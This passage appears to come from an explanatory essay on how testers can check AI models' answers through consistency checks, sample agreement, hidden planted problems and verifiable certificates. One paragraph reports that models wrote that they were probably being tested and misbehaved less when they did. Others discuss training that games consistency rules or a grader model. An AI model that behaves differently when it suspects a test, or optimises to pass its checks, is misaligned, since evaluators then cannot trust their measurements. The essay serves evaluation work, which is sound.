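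The early answers often reflected how the question was worded. When Mo and colleagues used two wordings at the same point in the first tenth of a chain, the answers differed 54% of the time, compared with 16% near the end. Requiring more readings to agree helped, but the model later changed about 7% of the settled answers, and by the time enough readings agreed, little computation was left to save. Here too, as Roy warned about iterative solvers, an output that has stopped changing may still be far from the final one.

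Agreement was a better guide to correctness once the model had finished. Agreement across the whole run accompanied a correct answer 97.8% of the time. For agreement across only the last five readings, the figure was 90.4%, about the same as for all finished answers, so knowing that the answer had settled by the end added little.

A user can also spend more computation by asking the same question several times. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two models whose reasoning can be switched on or off without changing anything else about the model. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the smaller model on 500 mathematics problems, the chance rose from 38% to 51%. Reasoning also made the models right more often, and the share of problems on which fewer than half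 of eight attempts succeeded fell from 37% to 14% on average. Reasoning therefore leaves fewer wrong answers, but repeating the question is less likely to expose them.

Althoubi also summarises a study by Ding in which GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the hard science questions where more than 80% of its attempts agreed. That study combined runs that students had submitted without recording the exact version of the model, so the percentage is uncertain. The result is still a reason not to treat a stable answer as correct.

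### What the numerical checks take for granted

The strength of a numerical check depends on four conditions. They are easy to overlook because ordinary code usually satisfies them, but AI models satisfy some of them only partly.

Theory must predict the result of the check, as it does for the rod code's order of accuracy. Checking for contradictions meets this condition just as well, because the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 1 whoever makes the forecast. Checking for agreement among samples or running a longer computation does not meet it. *Geometric Self-Distillation for Reasoning Generalization* (2026) reports that, as agreement increased, the accuracy of the most common answer rose from 60% to 89% with one training method but fell from 53% to 43% with another.

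The effect of further computation is equally hard to predict. Mo and colleagues cite a study in which forcing a model to continue reasoning raised its score on a mathematics competition from 50% to 57%. Althoubi cites another in which pushing models past their natural stopping point made them less accurate.

The program must also treat test problems and real ones alike. Pautz noted that a simulation code does this, but AI models do not always do so. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, and that they misbehaved less when they wrote this. Anthropic has since reported that its models can recognise tests. This evidence is mainly about misconduct, so it does not show how much less accurate a model might be on real questions than on planted ones.

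A model can respond differently to a test without recognising it as a test, because the test question may differ from the real one in ways that the tester considers irrelevant but that affect the model's answer. In Ding's study, reordering the options of multiple-choice questions reduced the accuracy of the majority answer from 50% to 29%. By contrast, reversing the order in which the rod code numbers its points would change only the last digits of its results.

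The third condition is that nobody has optimised the program to pass the check. The programmer of the rod code wanted correct temperatures, and second-order convergence followed. But AI companies train models on automatically graded problems, and researchers have also begun to train models for consistency. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) lists several studies in which training made a model's probabilities more coherent.

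Making a model's answers more consistent does not necessarily make them more accurate. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that also answers related questions and adjusts its answers to remove one kind of contradiction. This reduced that kind of contradiction, but did not reliably reduce others or improve accuracy. Fluri and colleagues got a similar result by instructing GPT-4 to consider the opposite of each question before answering. Large contradictions between an event and its opposite fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but those between different wordings of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

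The correlations between consistency and accuracy came from models that, as far as we know, nobody had trained on these rules. The correlations may weaken once developers train models on the rules, just as the energy check stopped being useful for the oscillator that rescaled its own energy. Using a second model as the grader has the same weakness. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that a grader's accuracy on a fixed set of answers does not show how well it will grade answers from a model trained to score well with it.

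Finally, a fault that causes one wrong result should cause many. The mistyped conductivity makes every temperature 1% too low, so a single test problem can reveal it. Leela's worst errors are scattered, and rotating or reflecting the board changed its rating by more than 0.5 in only about 180 of 200,000 cases. If a model fails on one question in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 random questions for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. Even if the model answered all of them correctly, its next answer could be wrong.

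Some faults in AI models are widespread, though. On the items that all nine of Kohli's judges got wrong, 51% of the mistakes were false reports of a contradiction. A fairly small test is enough to detect a bias like that.

### Hidden tests, programs and certificates

Testers can restore some of these conditions by hiding the test from the model. For forecasts, they can ask about an event in one conversation and its opposite in another, so that neither question looks artificial. Paleka and colleagues suggest drawing the rules at random for each question, or having another AI system look for the rules that a model is most likely to break. A model trained to satisfy one or two rules would then be less likely to pass.

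A tester can hide planted problems among real ones. Suppose the tester mixes in 300, the model cannot tell them apart from the real ones, and it solves them all. If its true error rate on such problems were 1%, the chance of solving all 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The tester can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 1%, but only for real problems that resemble the planted ones. The test also has to stay hidden, because developers who retrain the model whenever it fails and then reuse the same problems are optimising it to pass.

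A directed search can help find rare errors, whereas hiding the test does not help much. Fluri and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which keeps and alters the most promising cases, to look for chess positions on which Leela gave contradictory answers. At one level of search, it found up to nine times as many large contradictions as random sampling. Even if the algorithm found none, some could still exist.

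Testers can also require a certificate, which is extra information that lets them check an answer with little effort. Examples are the factors that show a number is not prime and a proof that a computer can verify step by step. A check like this needs only the first of the four conditions. Freivalds' test catches a wrong matrix product with the same minimum probability whether the error came from a typing mistake, a rare lapse or a model trained to deceive. The tester still has to make sure that the certificate is for the right question, because a proof can be correct even if the statement it proves is a misreading of what the user asked.

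Where no certificate exists, the tester can ask the model for a program. If the model supplies the rod code instead of the number 0.990, the tester has a program that does not change between runs. The tester can then check it with manufactured solutions, grid refinement and the heat balance, just like code written by a person, provided that the test problems are kept secret until the program is finished.

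The government could ask for a climate simulation instead of a percentage for the drought forecast. Testers could verify the code, but they would still need observations to validate its equations. Many forecasts, such as who will win an election, have no accepted equations. Paleka and colleagues have prepared 3,000 consistency checks on questions about events up to 2028. A contradiction can show that one of a model's forecasts is wrong before the events happen, but if a model never contradicts itself, evaluators will have to wait for the events to judge its forecasts.
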